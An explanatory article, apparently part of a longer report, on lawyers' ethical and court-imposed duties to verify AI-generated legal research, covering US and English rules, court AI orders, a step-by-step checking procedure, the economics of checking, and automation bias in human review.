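The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organization of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules are binding only in states that adopt them, and states often change the wording. Model Rule 1.1 requires "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Under one comment to the rule, lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The preparation required depends partly on what is at stake, according to another comment.

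California's Rule 1.1 is narrower than the ABA's version. A lawyer violates it only if the failure to act competently is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. One careless mistake about a deposit deadline could violate the ABA's version but probably not California's. The duty of competence is itself a local rule, and an assistant could get it wrong by giving a Los Angeles lawyer the ABA's text.

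Model Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct an important one they made earlier. They must also disclose a directly opposing authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it. A lawyer who cites California's 21-day limit in a Seattle case, mistakenly believing it applies, hasn't broken this rule, though they may have broken Rule 1.1 by not looking up Washington's statute. Once they find the statute, they have to correct the brief even if that hurts their client.

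Model Rule 5.1 makes a firm's partners responsible for measures that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A supervisor who learns of a violation in time to limit the damage but does nothing is also responsible for the violation. Model Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for work by people who aren't lawyers, such as the staff member who uploaded the documents in the Sixth Circuit's *Farris* case.

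In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, particularly if it has worked well for the lawyer before. A lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts can first test the tool on a smaller set, comparing its summaries with the contracts themselves. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the remaining contracts. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers should review the citations and analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling law.

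The contract example works because the sample resembles the contracts that the lawyer doesn't read. But with local law, good results for one state show little about results for another. A lawyer could use Opinion 512 to justify lighter checks on repeated questions about one state's well-known rules, but hardly on a first question about an unfamiliar city.

State bars have mostly followed the ABA's approach. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, which National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) identifies as Formal Opinion 2026-01, finds that AI creates no new ethical duties but puts existing ones in a new setting. Colorado made small changes to its rules in 2026. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* describes a new paragraph in the introductory section on the rules' scope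 and two changes to the comments on Rule 1.1. The drafting committee wanted wording that wouldn't need amending every time the technology changed.

California may go further. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes a draft comment under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. Read literally, this would end the sliding scale, because the lawyer with the contracts would have to verify every summary. The proposal is not in force. A state bar committee approved the package for another round of comments in June 2026 (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*), and comments are currently due by January 12, 2027 (State Bar of California, *Public Comment*). California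 lawyers do have updated practical guidance, which dates to May 2026 (Dent, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, 2026) and replaces a 2023 version. It now covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own (State Bar of California, *Agenda Item 6.3*).

### England since *Ayinde*

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) sets out the English position. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation or the National Archives' collection of judgments. They must do this before advising a client or going to court. The duty also covers a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as it covers one who relies on a trainee's work.

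One of the two cases behind the judgment concerned a homeless man who wanted temporary housing while his council reviewed its decision about him. His barrister wrote that a section of the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide it, but the section says "may", which gives the council a power rather than a duty. No citation checker would have caught that error. She also cited a case called *El Gendi*, which does not exist, under the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates, so a search for the number alone would have found a genuine judgment.

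The judgment also requires heads of chambers (barristers' shared offices) and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and courts will ask in future cases whether they did. The judges added that when a lawyer puts false citations before a court, a referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate, and public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

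The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice in August 2026 after 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, according to the New Law Journal. The notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), states that using AI does not reduce a solicitor's responsibility. Solicitors should make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and advances the argument. A real case may fail the relevance test if it comes from a legal system that doesn't govern the dispute. Supervisors remain accountable for work others do for them, and solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action.

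English lawyers probably won't have to tell courts that they used AI. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) describes the final report of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. The council would not require a declaration for claims and written arguments that name the lawyer responsible. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because evidence should be in the witness's own words. The committee that writes the courts' rules would still have to turn these recommendations into rules.

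### Discipline, sanctions and negligence

A lawyer who makes a mistake may have to answer to a regulator, a judge or a client who sues, and the legal question is different in each case. A regulator considers whether the lawyer broke a conduct rule, and can act even if the client lost nothing. Its penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the lawyer's license.

Judges impose sanctions to protect the court and the other parties, so sanctions usually concern something the lawyer filed or said in the case. The required state of mind varies with the penalty. Under *Ayinde*, an English court can order a lawyer to pay "wasted costs" for negligence that caused someone unnecessary expense. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. A lawyer can also breach the conduct rules without being fined, as the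 local counsel did in the Delaware case that Law360 reported.

In a negligence claim, often called malpractice in the United States, the client seeks compensation and must prove that the lawyer took less care than a reasonable lawyer would have and that this caused a loss. According to the ABA's introduction to the Model Rules, breaking a rule does not by itself give the client a claim, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the required standard of care. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, has warned its members that careless use of AI could expose them to negligence claims.

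Suppose a lawyer tells a landlord in Buffalo that she has 30 days to return a deposit, and the landlord sends her list of deductions on day 25. New York allows 14 days, so she has lost the right to keep any of the money. If she would otherwise have kept $3,000 for damage, she could claim roughly that amount from her lawyer. Nobody filed anything in court, so no judge has a reason to impose a sanction, and a regulator would probably hear of the mistake only if the landlord complained. Bad advice about local law is therefore more likely to lead to a negligence claim than to a sanction, and many such claims settle privately.

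### Court rules on AI are local too

Judges have responded to fabricated citations by writing rules of their own. Hundreds of state and federal judges have issued or changed orders about AI since 2023, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes trial courts that prohibit using generative AI to prepare filings, others that require lawyers to declare its use, and others that only remind lawyers of the existing rules.

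Florida and northern Texas have taken nearly opposite approaches. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) orders apply this to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, and list penalties up to dismissal of the case. The signer doesn't have to mention AI. Several local courts had required disclosure, but the state supreme court called the result a "patchwork" and barred them from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

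The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under a set heading. A lawyer who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared with generative AI. If the lawyer did use an AI assistant and forgot the disclosure, that certification is false, even if every citation is correct. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reports that a judge there sanctioned a lawyer for breaking this rule and the federal rule on signing court papers, not for fake citations.

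The opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025) quotes the required heading as beginning with "Generative", but the heading in the rule as the court adopted it begins with "Use of Generative". Unless the court changed the rule between adopting it and issuing the opinion, a lawyer who copied the heading from the opinion would get it slightly wrong.

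In Manhattan, rules on disclosing AI use can differ between courthouses a short walk apart. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) adopts a policy that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose AI use. Individual judges may still adopt a rule on AI, and the order encourages them to use its model rule. Judge Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan requires disclosure (Yeary, 2026).

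The rules also differ in what lawyers must certify when they sign. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) requires lawyers to name the AI tool and certify under penalty of perjury that they have confirmed the "use of good and applicable law". This requirement is unusual because it covers the error of citing real law from the wrong jurisdiction.

| Court | Must the signer disclose AI use? | What the signer certifies | Does it expressly cover real law from the wrong state? |
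|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | No | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | No |
| New York state judges who adopt the model rule | No | The signer has reviewed the paper and it contains nothing fabricated | No |
| Federal court, northern Texas | Yes, on the first page of a brief | If the brief has no disclosure, that no part was prepared with generative AI | No |
| Federal court, northern Georgia (standing order) | Yes, naming the tool | The document is accurate and uses good and applicable law | Yes |

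A "no" in the last column doesn't make the mistake acceptable. Florida's rule, for example, separately requires good grounds for the filing. But a lawyer who used the new Florida wording as a complete checklist could approve a brief about a Miami apartment that accurately cites California's deposit statute.

Some courts also regulate how lawyers check AI output. The Denton County District Courts in Texas require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human verified any AI-generated content using "traditional (non-AI) legal sources". Having a second AI assistant check the first would not meet this requirement.

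These rules make good test questions because they are recent and the wrong answer is predictable. An assistant that relies on articles from 2025 might tell a Florida lawyer to attach a local AI certificate that the state supreme court has since made obsolete.

### A checking procedure

Suppose a tenant leaves a privately rented apartment in San Francisco on October 5, 2026, and moves to Oregon. By December her landlord has sent nothing. She asks a lawyer in Portland about her security deposit. The lawyer's AI assistant says the landlord had 21 days under California Civil Code section 1950.5(g)(1). The lawyer could check the answer as follows.

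1. Confirm the governing jurisdiction. The apartment is in San Francisco, so California law and the city's ordinances apply, wherever the tenant lives now. The lawyer should also ask whether the government subsidizes the rent, because that could remove the city's interest requirement and bring in a federal regulation.

2. Open the official text. The state legislature publishes the code online. The 21-day limit is there, but in subdivision (h)(1). The assistant's citation is out of date, which is a reason to be careful with anything else it said about the statute.

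3. Confirm the date and any amendments. The governor approved the latest amendment in October 2025, and new California statutes normally take effect the following January 1. The tenant moved out after that, so the current text applies, and the landlord's time ran out on October 26.

4. Look for city and court rules. San Francisco's ordinance gives the tenant interest on a deposit that the landlord held for at least a year, due within 14 days of her departure, or October 19. If she sues in small claims court, the lawyer has to find that court's rules on exhibits and any standing order, and look again shortly before the hearing. Any rule on AI use belongs in the same search.

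5. Run a citator on the statute and the cases interpreting it, and read the main ones. This leads to *Granberry*, under which a landlord who missed the deadline in good faith can still claim unpaid rent and repairs in court. The tenant should hear about this before she decides to sue.

6. Ask local counsel where needed. A lawyer licensed only in Oregon generally shouldn't handle a California claim alone, and someone who works in San Francisco would know how the court treats late deposits. California also generally keeps lawyers from representing people at small claims hearings, so the tenant will need instructions that she can follow by herself.

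7. Record what was done. The note should list each provision, where the lawyer read it and on what date, the citator's result, and anything the lawyer looked for and didn't find. The SRA's code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and a note made at the time is much better evidence than memory.

The order of the steps matters because a lawyer who starts with step 5 can carefully verify the wrong rule. A citator will confirm that a California statute is good law even if the apartment is in another state. The assistant's answer in this example was nearly right, but it left out the interest, the landlord's possible counterclaim and the court's own requirements. Looking up its one citation would have revealed none of these.

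The tools for checking citations also have limits. Hicks explains that if someone pastes a whole paragraph into CourtListener's free lookup page, it checks only the first citation it finds. Free Law Project is still building a free citator, so lawyers need a paid service for step 5. The UNC Law Library notes that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation, which is how *El Gendi* could have slipped past a hurried reader. Lawyers should check that the case's name, court and date match the citation, then read the passage.

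An AI assistant can help with the procedure by suggesting which ordinances might exist, listing the cases that interpret a statute, or comparing two versions of a section, but the lawyer still has to open the sources.

### When skipping the check would save money

Suppose checking an answer takes half an hour at $300 an hour, or $150, and a wrong answer would cost $50,000. If p is the chance that the answer is right, skipping the check saves $150 but causes an average loss of (1 − p) × $50,000. Skipping pays only when

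(1 − p) × $50,000 < $150

which means that 1 − p is below 0.003, so p must be above 99.7%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the lawyer would save $150 at an average cost of $2,500.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake. If it catches only 80% of them, the check is worth less, but the threshold changes only slightly, to about 99.6%.

A lawyer would also need evidence that the assistant is that reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 independent answers with no mistakes, by the same reasoning as for a 1% error rate. Hardly any buyer will have a test that large for the local rules that most need checking.

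If the most the tenant could lose is a $2,000 deposit, however, skipping the check saves money on average whenever the answer is more than 92.5% likely to be right. Some current assistants may well reach that level on common questions. On this reasoning, a lawyer could routinely skip checks for clients with small claims and do them only for clients with large ones.

The conduct rules don't permit that, partly because the lawyer saves the half hour while the client bears the loss and may never learn that nobody looked up the statute. A false citation also wastes the opponent's and the court's time, and a client's consent can't excuse it. The Florida rule has no exception for a lawyer who was 99.8% sure that a case existed.

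Cost still affects the duty to some extent. Rule 1.1 requires "reasonably necessary" preparation, which depends partly on the stakes. A client can agree to a limited service, such as a half-hour consultation, if the limit is reasonable and the client understands it. The lawyer could then tell the client that the state deadline is confirmed but that nobody has checked the city's ordinances. The client can decide whether finding out is worth another $150, which she couldn't do if the lawyer said nothing.

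### Whether a tool that declines can reduce the duty

Assistants that decline, ask a question or narrow their answers when they are likely to be wrong are easier to work with, and some lawyers might argue that their answers also need less checking. Opinion 512 partly supports this argument because it lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the lawyer's experience with it. If an assistant reliably holds back when it is likely to be wrong, its remaining answers deserve more trust.

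Assistant B, the invented assistant in the scoring example, refused 18 questions, so the lawyer knew exactly which ones needed research from scratch. That saved work, but about 6% of its answers were wrong. When a check costs $150 and an error costs $50,000, skipping the check breaks even at an error rate of 0.3%, and Assistant B's rate was 20 times that. A lawyer who assumed that an answer was correct because Assistant B hadn't refused would have passed all five mistakes on to clients.

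Regulators and courts have given little sign that they would accept the argument for a filing. The SRA says that using AI does not "reduce, remove or replace" professional responsibility, and the Sixth Circuit requires lawyers to verify every citation, whichever tool they used. Neither addressed tools that decline to answer, so the question is not completely settled for internal work. A lawyer deciding which of 50 states to research first could reasonably rely on a well-tested assistant, provided someone checks the law before a client acts on it.

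An assistant that states what it hasn't checked could even make a lawyer's position worse. If it wrote "I haven't checked San Francisco's ordinances" and the lawyer didn't check them either, the client could use that sentence as evidence of negligence, because the lawyer knew about the gap. Such an answer is most useful as a list of the remaining work, and a firm could require a note beside each unchecked item before sending the advice.

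### Whether human review works

All of these rules assume that a person who reviews an assistant's work will find its mistakes, but the sanction cases give reasons to doubt this. The lawyer in *Farris*, for example, spent hours working on his draft and still missed the errors in it. These cases can't show how often review fails, though, because they don't include lawyers who caught the mistakes.

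Experiments in medicine have more directly measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

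Lawyers can check a deposit deadline in the statute, an advantage over those radiologists, who had to judge an ambiguous image. Lawyers are most like the radiologists when they only read the assistant's draft and ask whether it sounds right, because rereading the draft won't show whether it has the right number of days.

The evidence from legal work is thinner. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI (which searches legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview (used without such a search), or no AI. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work. The students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those without AI, but the o1-preview group handed in more, so the students' review did not remove all the errors the model added. Students aren't practicing lawyers with a license at risk, and both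 tools are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which could make reviewers less alert to the ones that remain.

A firm can make review more dependable by having the reviewer look up the rule and write down the answer and its source before reading the assistant's version. That way, the reviewer can't be persuaded by a fluent draft. This takes longer, so a firm might reserve it for deadlines, amounts of money and anything that depends on a city or court rule.

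Firms can also test their reviewers much as they test assistants. A partner could put 30 real rules from the wrong state into internal practice drafts and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 24, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If an assistant is wrong 6% of the time, reviewers who miss one mistake in five would reduce the share of answers with errors to about 1.2%, which is still four times the 0.3% break-even rate in the $50,000 example.
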